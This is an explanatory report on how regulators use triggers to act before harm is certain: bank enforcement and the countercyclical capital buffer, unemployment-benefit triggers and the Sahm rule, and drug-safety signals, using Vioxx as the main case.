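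GAO's case rests mainly on banks that failed, so any sign they shared may look more reliable than it is. A rule that restricted every bank whose assets doubled between 2019 and 2021 would have applied to both SVB and Signature more than a year before they failed. To judge that rule, a regulator would also need to know how many banks grew as fast and survived. The peer median of 33 per cent shows that a typical bank grew far less, but not how many banks doubled their assets. Banks would also have a reason to adjust whatever figure the rule used to avoid being restricted.

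A trigger based on time does not require regulators to choose a financial ratio. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider enforcement when a bank has left a serious concern uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, which usually lasts about a year. GAO applied this rule to Signature Bank and found that examiners would have had to consider enforcement as early as 2019. They could still have decided against it if they justified the decision in writing, so the FDIC told GAO that it would make escalation the expected response.

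Two of the three federal bank regulators have since raised the standard of evidence for acting. A joint rule from the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, took effect on 2 November (Federal Register, 2026). It defines an "unsafe or unsound" practice, one of the main legal grounds for an enforcement order, as one that departs from prudent standards and either has materially harmed the bank's finances or is likely to harm them or cause the insurance fund a loss. To issue a formal warning, examiners need only reasonably expect such harm under foreseeable conditions or find an actual breach of banking law.

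Critics of the proposal argued that supervisors who wait until harm is likely will often act too late, and that the standard would stop them acting on improbable but severe risks. The cost-loss rule supports the second objection, since a 10 per cent chance of a multibillion-dollar failure can easily justify a cheap order to one bank. The agencies considered setting a threshold, such as 10 or 51 per cent, but declined because nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely. They also rejected the claim that weak internal policies are a leading indicator of financial trouble, saying it did not match their experience as supervisors.

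The rule is more flexible than the word "likely" suggests. The agencies will accept a smaller harm as material at a riskier bank, and they say that a missing emergency funding plan, one of the defects at Signature, can count as a risk to the insurance fund. They also say that under the new standard examiners could have warned SVB about rising interest rates throughout 2022. But SVB had received warnings about its risk management since 2018 and never received an enforcement order. The rule also does not cover the Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor.

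### The countercyclical capital buffer

Prompt corrective action deals with one bank at a time and begins after its capital has fallen. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, designed the countercyclical capital buffer in 2010 to act earlier and apply to all banks at once. Regulators raise the buffer during a credit boom so that banks hold more capital, and release it in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

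The recommended trigger statistic is the credit-to-GDP gap. This is the total debt of households and non-financial firms as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-run trend of the same percentage. The trend comes from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a method of drawing a smooth line through an uneven series. If y is the credit ratio and g the trend in each quarter t, the filter picks the values of g that minimise

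Σ(yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ[(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

The left-hand sum measures how far the trend is from the data, and the right-hand sum measures how sharply the trend bends. With λ at zero the trend would equal the data, and as λ grows the trend approaches a straight line. The Basel guide sets λ at 400,000, so the trend bends very slowly. The filter is one-sided, meaning the trend for any quarter uses only data up to that quarter, which is all an official would have had at the time.

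If credit as a share of GDP is less than 2 percentage points above its trend, the recommended buffer is zero. For a gap of 2 to 10 points, the buffer as a percentage of risk-weighted assets is 0.3125 times the gap, minus 0.625. Above 10 points it stays at 2.5 per cent, although national authorities may go higher. For example, if credit is 126 per cent of GDP and the trend is 120 per cent, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25 per cent. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 100 billion euros must then hold an extra 1.25 billion in capital.

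Banks usually have up to 12 months to comply with an increase in the countercyclical capital buffer. Döme and Sigmund (2025) point out in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, a study published by the Austrian central bank, that the credit and GDP figures often arrive 6 to 12 months late. The buffer may therefore take effect 18 to 24 months after the borrowing that called for it. Germany announced a buffer of 0.25 per cent in the second quarter of 2019 and cancelled it in March 2020, before it took effect.

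### An empty buffer in 2020

About 85 jurisdictions have introduced a framework for the buffer since 2016, but only 17 had a rate above zero when the pandemic began. In an International Monetary Fund paper, *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, Miettinen and Nier (2025) partly blame the credit-to-GDP gap. After a boom, the filter used to calculate the trend still includes the boom years, so the trend stays high while actual credit falls. If a country's credit ratio climbs to 180 per cent of GDP, then drops to 150 while the slow-moving trend has reached 170, the gap is −20 points, and credit could grow by 22 per cent of GDP before the guide recommended any buffer. In Döme and Sigmund's data for the European Union, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023, the median gap was about −17 points, and three quarters of the observations were below −5.

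The gap also could not have predicted the pandemic crisis, which did not start with a credit boom. Most of the 17 countries with a buffer released all of it. Studies of Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and the euro area found that the releases supported lending, especially by banks close to their minimum capital. But governments were also guaranteeing loans and restricting bank dividends, so the effect of the releases is hard to isolate.

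Many regulators have since stopped waiting for the gap and set a positive neutral buffer, a rate above zero that applies when risks look normal. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists at least 17 jurisdictions that had adopted this approach or were about to, with target rates from 0.5 per cent in Greece to 2 per cent in the United Kingdom, Sweden, the Netherlands and Poland. Hong Kong had to change its law, which had allowed a buffer only in response to excessive credit growth. The Philippine central bank followed in May 2026, according to the Inquirer's *BSP to finally enforce tighter capital buffer rules on banks*. Switzerland instead has a general buffer of zero and a separate one of 2.5 per cent on Swiss residential mortgages, according to the Swiss National Bank's *Basel III countercyclical capital buffer*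 (2026).

A positive neutral buffer works more like insurance than a trigger. Banks bear its cost every year, and regulators only have to recognise a crisis when it comes, rather than predict it. Miettinen and Nier argue that the cost is moderate if regulators phase the buffer in while banks are profitable, since banks can then meet it from retained earnings without cutting loans. The Bank of England released its buffer after the 2016 vote to leave the European Union and again in the pandemic, two events it could not have anticipated.

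### Would the buffer have paid for the 2008 crisis?

Döme and Sigmund defend the original guide but find that hardly any authorities use it. If authorities followed it, their buffer rates would rise by about one point for every point in the recommended rate. Across 29 European countries from 2015 to 2023, the estimated effect was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Countries with a positive neutral policy set rates about one point higher than the others, but that is close to true by definition. The test also provides little evidence of how authorities would respond to a strong signal, because the gap was negative in most countries for most of the period.

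Their back-test estimates how much capital the buffer would have required if the guide had existed before the crisis. For each EU country with a positive recommended rate, they multiplied the rate by bank credit and by the ratio of risk-weighted to total assets in 2007. For Spain at the end of 2006, 2.5 per cent of 61 per cent of 1,497 billion euros comes to 22.8 billion. The EU total is 287 billion euros, more than the 240 billion that government support for financial institutions cost from 2007 to 2017, according to the Eurostat (2018) figure they cite. They conclude that the buffer could have saved taxpayers much of that money.

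The total appears to contain a large error. The study's country table lists Hungarian bank credit in 2006 as 11.3 trillion euros, almost ten times the figure for Italy, which had a far larger economy. The number looks like forints labelled as euros, and the figures for Denmark, Sweden and the Czech Republic also seem to be in national currencies. Converting all four figures to euros at late-2006 exchange rates changes the result completely.

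| Country | Extra capital in the study (billion euros) | After conversion (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 182.2 | 0.7 |
| Denmark | 25.8 | 3.5 |
| Sweden | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| Czech Republic | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| Seven euro-area countries | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Total | 287.5 | 61.5 |

On the converted figures, the buffer would have covered about a quarter of the state support. The country table omits the United Kingdom, then an EU member, and adding it would raise the total. In one respect, though, even 61.5 billion may be too high, because Döme and Sigmund assume that banks would have raised new capital for the whole buffer. They describe their total as an upper bound because banks that already held more than the minimum could have met part of the requirement without raising more.

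Using an EU-wide total also assumes that capital in one country can pay for losses in another, but extra capital in Spanish banks would not have helped Germany. The recommended rates for Belgium and the Netherlands had fallen to zero by the end of 2006, and Germany is not among the countries with a positive rate. Yet Germany was the only euro-area country whose deficit rose noticeably in 2008 because of support for its financial sector, according to the European Central Bank (ECB, 2018).

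Where the guide gave a signal, the buffer it recommended was often too small. Irish banks would have held about 4.7 billion euros more capital at the end of 2006 under the guide, but the Irish state eventually put about 64 billion into them. For British banks, the guide would have recommended a buffer of 1.84 per cent at the end of 2006. The Bank of England estimates that they would have needed 3.5 to 5 per cent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending.

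The back-test is more convincing about timing. The recommended buffer for Spain, Ireland, Greece and Portugal was at its maximum in every quarter from the start of 2004, more than three years before the crisis. Even after the 12-month notice period, the full buffer would have been in place well before the crisis. Döme and Sigmund use this to dispute the common view that the gap reacts too slowly, and they are right for these countries.

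But this is a single crisis, and the test favours the guide because the Basel Committee chose the filter and the 2 and 10 point lines after seeing that crisis. The back-test is also lenient about false alarms, because Döme and Sigmund treat a signal as correct if at least one of several databases records a financial or banking crisis in that country between 2007 and 2009. Australia, where the guide would have required the full 2.5 per cent from the end of 2004, therefore counts as a success, even though no large Australian bank failed.

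## How well have unemployment triggers tracked recessions?

Unemployment rises in every recession, whereas capital ratios still looked strong just before the bank failures of 2023. Since 1970 US law has used unemployment to decide when people can draw unemployment benefits for longer. *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, a 2019 paper by the economist Claudia Sahm, proposed a second trigger, now known as the Sahm rule, to start cash payments to households. Both triggers usually detect a recession, but the benefits trigger has often turned on late and off early, and the Sahm rule gave a false alarm in 2024.

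### The Extended Benefits triggers

In most states, a worker who loses a job can draw unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks. The Extended Benefits programme automatically adds 13 or 20 weeks in any state where unemployment is high enough, and the state normally pays half the cost.

The programme uses two unemployment rates. The insured rate is the number of people drawing regular benefits divided by the number of jobs the insurance covers. States calculate it weekly from their own claims records. The total rate is the share of the labour force that is out of work and looking for a job, and it comes from monthly surveys. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese list the thresholds in *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*.

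| Rate | Threshold | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured, 13-week average | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks of the last two years | 13 | All states |
| Insured, 13-week average | 6% | None | 13 | Optional |
| Total, three-month average | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the last two years | 13 | Optional |
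| Total, three-month average | 8% | Same as for 6.5% | 20 | Optional |

A state that switches on stays on for at least 13 weeks, and one that switches off stays off for at least 13.

The insured rate misses most of the unemployed. The self-employed and people without recent earnings generally cannot claim regular benefits, and states usually turn away those who quit without good cause. In 2018 only 28 per cent of unemployed people drew regular benefits. At that share, a state with 10 per cent unemployment would have an insured rate of about 3 per cent, well short of the threshold. The share rises in recessions, but the national insured rate peaked at only 3.3 per cent in the 1990–91 recession and 3.0 per cent in the 2001 recession. The total rate is a better guide, but states that adopt it must pay half of the extra benefits. Up to 2019, no more than 11 states had adopted it at any time,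 except in 2009–13, when the federal government paid the whole cost. The number rose to about half of the states during the pandemic, when federal money was available again, according to *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, a 2021 policy brief by Bell, Hedin and colleagues.

Another problem is that the look-back, which compares a state's unemployment rate with its rate in earlier years, can end the extra weeks while unemployment is still high. If the rate rises to 9 per cent and stays there, after two years it is only 100 per cent of its earlier level, and the rule requires 110.

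### Late on, early off

The Great Recession began in December 2007, when unemployment was 5 per cent. If the 6.5 per cent threshold had applied to the whole country, it would have been met a year later, on the figures for December 2008. California's programme did not switch on until 28 March 2009, when the state's total unemployment rate was already 9.7 per cent. The extra delay probably arose because states had little incentive to adopt the total-rate trigger until the federal government took over the full cost that February. Nearly all activations from 2008 to 2013 came through the total-rate trigger.

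California's Extended Benefits ended in May 2012, when unemployment was 10.9 per cent, higher than when they started. Congress had by then let states compare their rate with those of the previous three years instead of two, but California's had not been 9.9 per cent or lower in the same months of any of those years, as the rule required. Nearly 100,000 people lost the benefits, according to Bell and colleagues.

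The insured rate could not keep the programme going in California because, since 1980, it has excluded people who have moved from regular to extended benefits. The official figure was 3.89 per cent. Bell and colleagues calculate that including those people would have raised it to 7.56 per cent and kept it above the 6 per cent threshold until about September.

In 2020 the same omission affected most of the country. Minnesota's programme switched on in early May, within three months of the start of the pandemic recession, and programmes switched on in every other state except South Dakota that year. As people used up their 26 weeks of regular benefits and moved to extended benefits, they dropped out of the insured rate. By December the rate in Minnesota was 4.80 per cent, just under the threshold, so the state's extra weeks ended. With people on extended benefits included, it would have been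 7.41 per cent and rising. The programme switched off early in this way in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been drawing benefits from it. Some of them could move to a temporary federal programme, which Congress renewed just after Christmas, so the number who lost all support is unknown.

### Congress on top of the trigger

Isaacs and Whittaker (2020), in *Comparing the Congressional Response to the Great Recession and the COVID-19-Related Recession*, count nine times since 1958 that Congress set up temporary extra unemployment benefits, seven of them after Extended Benefits existed. The programmes of 1991 and 2002 began after their recessions had ended. Congress acted faster in 2008, about seven months after the recession began. But it passed 12 laws by the end of 2012 to create, amend and extend the programme, which lapsed five times in those years. At the peak,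 a worker in a state with high unemployment could draw benefits for 99 weeks.

The temporary programmes also hid the automatic one, because people eligible for both drew the emergency benefits first. A federal advisory council concluded in 1994 that the temporary programmes were badly timed and badly targeted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014). The council wanted a total-rate threshold of 6.5 per cent. It also wanted to remove the look-back, which is still in force, because it said the rule made benefits start too late and stop too early.

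### A replacement for Extended Benefits

Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese propose dropping the look-back and having the federal government pay the full cost, so that states have no reason to refuse the total-rate trigger. They would also add two thresholds, so that people could draw regular and extended benefits for 60 weeks in all at 9 per cent unemployment and for 73 weeks at 10 per cent. Whenever a state's trigger was on, everyone on unemployment insurance there would get an extra $50 a week. They would also make it easier to qualify for regular benefits.

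The $50 matters because a higher weekly payment reaches people who have just lost their jobs. Longer benefits, even if triggered on the first day of a recession, would pay nothing for half a year to someone who lost a job that month, because that person would still have 26 weeks of regular benefits to use up. In Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese's simulation of a recession like that of 2007–09, only 0.8 per cent of the labour force had been out of work for 27 to 46 weeks after one year.

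In that scenario, ending the look-back, adding the thresholds and paying the $50 would together add $28.5 billion a year to the existing programme's cost of $15.7 billion. The $50 accounts for $17.6 billion of the increase. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese don't expect a large effect on the economy. They estimate that each federal dollar would raise output by 50 cents to a dollar, but cannot rule out zero or two dollars. The stronger argument for the change is that it would help people who run out of benefits.

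A more sensitive trigger would also fire more often when no slump was coming, and economists disagree about how much harm that would do. An earlier study by Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis looked at extensions that states had granted because of errors in the first published unemployment rates. It found that an extra month of benefits changed the unemployment rate by no more than 0.04 percentage points in either direction. Most of those extensions came when benefits were already long. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, which uses five decades of state data, also finds minimal effects in that case but a substantial effect on unemployment when benefits are short. A false alarm in an otherwise normal economy would lengthen benefits from 26 weeks, so it is closer to the case with the substantial effect.

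Some of these ideas are now in a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act*, which would provide full federal funding, change the triggers and add weeks of benefits when unemployment is high.

### The Sahm rule

Extended Benefits depends mainly on how high unemployment is, while the Sahm rule depends on how fast it has risen. The rule fires when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. Averaging smooths out monthly noise, and measuring the change avoids having to decide what level of unemployment is normal, which varies over the decades.

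The table works through the rule for 2024, using the rates as first published.

| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | Lowest average in previous 12 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3.9% | 3.77% | 3.50% | 0.27 |
| March | 3.8% | 3.80% | 3.50% | 0.30 |
| April | 3.9% | 3.87% | 3.50% | 0.37 |
| May | 4.0% | 3.90% | 3.53% | 0.37 |
| June | 4.1% | 4.00% | 3.57% | 0.43 |
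| July | 4.3% | 4.13% | 3.60% | 0.53 |

Sahm wanted the rule to trigger payments worth 0.7 per cent of GDP in total. If unemployment rose by 2 points or more, the payments would continue in later years, shrinking as unemployment fell. She also proposed a discretionary version, in which Congress would settle the details in advance and vote on the payments once the rule fired.

Her back-test covers 1970 to 2018 and uses the figures officials had at the time. The rule fired in all six recessions and at no other time. The table compares the month that triggered the rule with the date the National Bureau of Economic Research announced that a recession had begun.

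| Recession began | Rule fired on figures for | Official announcement |
|---|---|---|
| November 1973 | March 1974 | None (no committee yet) |
| January 1980 | April 1980 | June 1980 |
| July 1981 | November 1981 | January 1982 |
| July 1990 | November 1990 | April 1991 |
| March 2001 | June 2001 | November 2001 |
| December 2007 | April 2008 | December 2008 |

Each unemployment figure came out early in the following month, so the rule signalled a recession about one month before the official announcement in 1980 and seven months before it in 2008. It did not predict any of these recessions, since the economy had already been shrinking for at least three months in every case. It also did not show how bad a recession would be. Sahm notes that unemployment rose by similar amounts before the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, although the later one was far worse.

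The rule would not always have acted before Congress. It would have fired about a year before the tax rebates of March 1975, which President Ford signed after unemployment had risen by nearly 3 points in 12 months, according to Brookings (2022). But Congress approved rebates in February 2008, before the rule fired, and passed its main pandemic relief law on 27 March 2020, six weeks before the April unemployment rate of 14.7 per cent triggered the rule. For those two recessions, the stronger argument for Sahm's plan is that it would have kept support going. After the Great Recession, the last broad tax cut for households expired in early 2013, when unemployment was still 2.7 points above its pre-recession level.

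Six recessions are a small sample, and Sahm chose the threshold after seeing them, much as the Basel Committee chose its credit thresholds after the 2008 crisis. A threshold that fits the United States may not fit other countries. For Australia, Econbrowser's *Sahm Rule* (2026) uses the Reserve Bank of Australia's preferred threshold of 0.75 points, which a surprise jump in unemployment in November 2026 did not reach. Sahm has objected to applying the rule to single US states. At one point 20 states, with more than 40 per cent of the US labour force, met the rule's condition while the country was not in recession.

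### The 2024 signal

On 2 August 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published the July unemployment rate, which triggered the Sahm rule. That day Sahm told Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, that she did not think the economy was in recession. She was right, as the National Bureau of Economic Research had still not declared a recession for 2024 or 2025 by April 2026, and DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* reports that output kept growing.

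Sahm's explanation is that unemployment can rise because more people are looking for work, as well as because fewer people have it. In a column reported by Fortune (2024), she wrote that the rule does not distinguish between these causes and can look more ominous when the labour force is growing fast, as it was then because of immigration. Suppose a town has 1,000 people in its labour force and 40 of them are unemployed, a rate of 4.0 per cent. Twenty newcomers arrive, of whom 13 find jobs and seven are still looking. The rate rises to 4.6 per cent, enough to set off the rule, although 13 more people are working and nobody has lost a job.

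She had given this warning before the rule fired, so it was not an excuse made afterwards. But growth in the labour force explains only part of the rise in unemployment. The consultancy RSM (2024) attributed at least 19 per cent of the previous year's increase to the larger labour force. Taking 19 per cent off the July reading of 0.53 gives 0.43, which is below the threshold, but most of the rise remains. According to the blog MishTalk, the labour force was larger in the third month than at the start in seven of ten past recessions, so a growing labour force doesn't prove that a signal is false.

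The signal was also very close to the threshold. Mike Shedlock, who writes MishTalk, recalculated it from unrounded monthly rates and got 0.49, according to Wikipedia's article *Sahm rule*, so on his figures the rule did not fire. Employ America, a research group, cites such cases as a reason not to treat one number as the border between safety and danger. It points to the economists Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez, whose own indicator gives a probability of recession that rises as the indicator goes from 0.3 to 0.8 points.

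The same weakness can also make a trigger miss a recession. If ten people in the town lose their jobs and ten unemployed people give up looking, the rate stays at about 4.0 per cent. The Sahm rule stood at 0.00 on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026). The next day's jobs report showed a small fall in payrolls, which does not prove there was a slump, but the zero reading does not rule one out. A simulation study described by Alpha Architect also urges caution before concluding that there is no recession because the Sahm rule has not triggered.

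### Job losses that these triggers would miss

Both triggers suit a slump in which many kinds of employer lay people off within a few months. In a labour force of 170 million, the number of unemployed people must rise by about 850,000 to set off the Sahm rule. If 400,000 office workers lost their jobs at once and all of them looked for new ones, the national rate would rise by about 0.24 percentage points, less than half of what the rule requires. In a state with a labour force of 5 million and 4 per cent unemployment, another 125,000 people would have to be out of work to reach the lowest threshold for Extended Benefits that is based on the total unemployment rate.

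A slow rise in unemployment can escape the Sahm rule because the low point moves up with the average. If unemployment rises steadily by 0.04 points a month, the average is never more than 0.48 points above its low of the previous 12 months. The rate could climb from 4.0 to 6.4 per cent in five years without setting off the rule, and it would still be just below the 6.5 per cent threshold for Extended Benefits. The look-back could then delay the extra weeks of benefits further or end them early, because it too is easier to meet when unemployment rises quickly.

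Other losses are missing from one or both unemployment rates. A 61-year-old clerk who retires early after a layoff and stops looking for work drops out of the total rate, and a freelance translator whose clients stop calling usually never appears in the insured rate. A graduate who cannot find a first job counts as unemployed in the survey but cannot claim benefits without an earnings record. Someone who moves from a well-paid job to a poorly paid one counts as employed throughout. If firms shrink mainly by not replacing people who leave, the insured rate may rise little because there are few layoffs, and the total rate will rise only to the extent that the people they would have hired keep looking for work.

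## How do medicines regulators act before harm is proved?

Medicines regulators rely mostly on discretionary triggers, unlike bank capital rules and unemployment benefits, which use fixed thresholds. A worrying pattern in trials, reports or medical records prompts an investigation, and officials then decide whether to warn doctors, pause a product or remove it. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale for more than four years after a trial linked it to heart attacks. US officials halted one vaccine in 1999 after 15 reports of harm and another in 2021 after six.

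### Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen can cause ulcers and bleeding in the stomach. The drug company Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to relieve arthritis pain with less risk of these side effects, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the Senate in November 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken Vioxx in trials before approval, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes.

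Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR, in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either a high dose of Vioxx or naproxen. By the time it ended in March 2000, heart attacks had occurred in 20 patients on Vioxx and four on naproxen. The journal article that November counted only 17 of the 20 Vioxx cases, because the other three came after a cut-off date that Merck had set. According to Senator Charles Grassley (2004), who chaired the hearing, Merck gave the findings to the FDA in June 2000, the agency's advisers discussed them in February 2001, and the label changed on 11 April 2002. The new label described the heart attacks and advised against long-term use of the high dose, but Vioxx stayed on sale.

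Merck's main argument for waiting was that naproxen, which makes blood less likely to clot, had protected the patients who took it. VIGOR could not settle this because it had no placebo group, as the researchers thought that patients with rheumatoid arthritis would not tolerate months without pain relief. But for naproxen alone to produce a fivefold difference, it would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks, which is implausible and far more than aspirin prevents. Observational studies later put the reduction at about 14 per cent, which would make a harmless drug look only 1.16 times as risky as naproxen.

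The FDA also had mixed evidence. Kweder testified that a placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's patients showed no extra risk at 14 months, and that studies of medical records gave conflicting results, partly because smoking, diabetes and aspirin use are hard to allow for. The agency therefore waited for long placebo-controlled trials already under way. Mukherjee (2001) and two fellow cardiologists had published a warning in August 2001, after finding that 0.74 per cent of VIGOR's Vioxx patients had heart attacks each year, compared with 0.52 per cent of people on placebo in other trials. The two groups differed in age and health, and even the cardiologists asked for more trials rather than a withdrawal.

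Vioxx did reduce serious stomach and bowel complications, which occurred in VIGOR at a rate of 0.6 per 100 patients a year on Vioxx and 1.4 on naproxen. For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, the Vioxx group had eight fewer of these complications and about six more heart attacks than the naproxen group. A patient with a history of bleeding ulcers and a healthy heart might reasonably have chosen Vioxx, but many other patients had little to gain from it.

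The trial that ended the dispute, APPROVe, was designed to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. It compared 1,287 patients on a standard dose with 1,299 on placebo. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports 46 confirmed clotting events, mostly heart attacks and strokes, on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. The difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment. An outside board reviewed the safety data periodically, but the trial had no formal stopping rule to set in advance how large a difference would end it. About two months before the planned end, the board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

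Pooling every trial available at the end of 2000 is one way to check whether the risk could have been detected sooner. It gives a relative risk of heart attack of 2.30, but nearly half of those heart attacks came from VIGOR, so the pooled figure largely repeats that trial's disputed result. A back-test of Merck's 30 placebo-controlled trials avoids the argument about naproxen. It counts deaths and clotting events among 20,152 participants, using the data available at each date.

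| Data available by | Risk on Vioxx relative to placebo | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

Three more years of data after June 2001 narrowed the interval but hardly changed the estimate. The back-test makes an early decision look better than it should, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Even so, by the time the label changed, the evidence against Vioxx no longer depended on the comparison with naproxen.

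### How many people did Vioxx harm?

The FDA safety scientist David Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, began with an estimate of nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, which he called extremely conservative. He preferred a range of 88,000 to 139,000, of which he thought 30 to 40 per cent were fatal. His method multiplies three quantities:

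extra cases = years of use × normal yearly rate × (relative risk − 1)

US pharmacies filled 106.7 million Vioxx prescriptions, and 17.6 per cent were for the high dose. Graham's range implies about 7.3 million patient-years of use, or 25 days per prescription. He used relative risks from Merck's own trials, taking 5 for the high dose from VIGOR and 2 for the standard dose from APPROVe. The normal rate of serious heart disease in comparable patients was between 7.9 and 12.4 per 1,000 a year.

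| Dose | Patient-years | Relative risk | Extra cases at 7.9 per 1,000 | Extra cases at 12.4 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.3 million | 5 | 40,600 | 63,700 |
| Standard | 6.0 million | 2 | 47,500 | 74,600 |
| Total | 7.3 million | | 88,100 | 138,300 |

Kweder objected that the figures came from a model with many assumptions and were not real deaths, and that the model ignored the stomach bleeds Vioxx had prevented, PBS NewsHour reported. Her colleague Steven Galson called the figures "junk science", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*. Merck's chief executive, Ray Gilmartin, said nobody could estimate the number from the available data, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer’s Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events*.

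Any such estimate must come from a model, because a doctor cannot tell which heart attacks a drug caused. The weakest assumption is the relative risk of 2 for the standard dose, which accounts for more than half of the total. In APPROVe the excess appeared only after 18 months, but many patients took Vioxx for only a few weeks. Graham's own study of patients in California found relative risks of 1.47 for the standard dose and 3.58 for the high dose, compared with the rival drug Celebrex. With those values, the totals fall to between 49,000 and 76,000. The true figure is uncertain by a factor of several, but the delay would look harmless only if the figure were far below all these estimates.

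### Signals in voluntary reports

Drug trials rarely include enough people to reveal rare harms, so regulators also collect spontaneous reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. In March 2026 the FDA began replacing its databases for medicines and vaccines with a single one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*.

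The database shows how many people reported a problem but not how many took the drug. Analysts work around this with disproportionality analysis, in which they check whether an event makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports.

| | Reports of liver failure | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 980 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 98,500 |

The reporting odds ratio divides the odds in the upper row by the odds in the lower one, which gives (20 × 98,500) / (980 × 500), or 4.0. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, a study of slow-developing side effects, gives the usual formula for the uncertainty, which is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. Here that is 0.45. Adding it to and subtracting it from the natural logarithm of the ratio, then converting back, gives a 95 per cent interval of 2.6 to 6.3. A common threshold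 for a signal is at least three reports and a lower limit above 1, which *Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate* applies to a drug for high potassium. With 20 reports and a lower limit of 2.6, liver failure would count as a signal for the drug in the table.

Under-reporting weakens the test even when it affects every drug equally. If doctors had filed only a tenth of these reports, the four counts would be 2, 98, 50 and 9,850. The ratio would still be 4.0, but with only two reports and an interval from 0.96 to 16.8, the result would fail both parts of the threshold. Doctors also report side effects selectively. A heart attack in a 74-year-old with arthritis would not seem unusual, so few doctors would think to blame a painkiller. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With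 Rofecoxib*, put under-reporting of serious reactions above 90 per cent and note that spontaneous reports are particularly poor at detecting common events.

Reports of other side effects can also hide a signal. If the invented drug caused 4,000 extra reports of nausea, its ratio for liver failure would fall to 0.8 even though just as many patients had liver failure. Publicity has the opposite effect, known as stimulated reporting. If a news story led doctors to report 20 more cases they would otherwise have ignored, the ratio would double to 8.0 with no change in risk. Paying for reports could do the same. The US health department announced in October 2026 that it would reimburse doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects, according to Healthcare Dive's *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (2026). More complete reports would be useful, but thresholds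 based on the older, sparser reports would then raise more false alarms.

For these reasons *Integrated pharmacovigilance assessment of drug-associated cholangitis*, a study of drugs and bile-duct inflammation, treats such signals as hypotheses rather than evidence of cause. Similarly, the FDA publishes lists of potential signals, which prompt a review but do not by themselves restrict a drug.

### Checking medical records every week

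Medical records contain the denominator that voluntary reports lack. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with several large healthcare organisations, compares the number of cases in vaccinated people each week with the number that would normally occur. Its main method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, developed by the statistician Martin Kulldorff and his colleagues. Like Lorden's version of CUSUM for an unknown new rate, it uses whichever increase in risk fits the data best. If c is the number of cases so far and μ the number expected, and c is larger than μ, the score is

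μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)

Suppose the analysts plan to follow a vaccine until normal rates would have produced 10 cases, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The alarm then sounds at a score of about 3.5. If they expect two cases by the eighth week and find six, the score is 2.6 and they keep watching. A seventh case would raise the score to 3.8 and set off the alarm. The threshold allows for weekly checking.

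An alarm still needs checking, because the expected number of cases may be wrong. In January 2023 the CDC and FDA announced that the Datalink had shown a possible increase in strokes among people over 65 after a Pfizer-BioNTech booster. Other databases showed no increase, and the agencies kept recommending the booster while they investigated.

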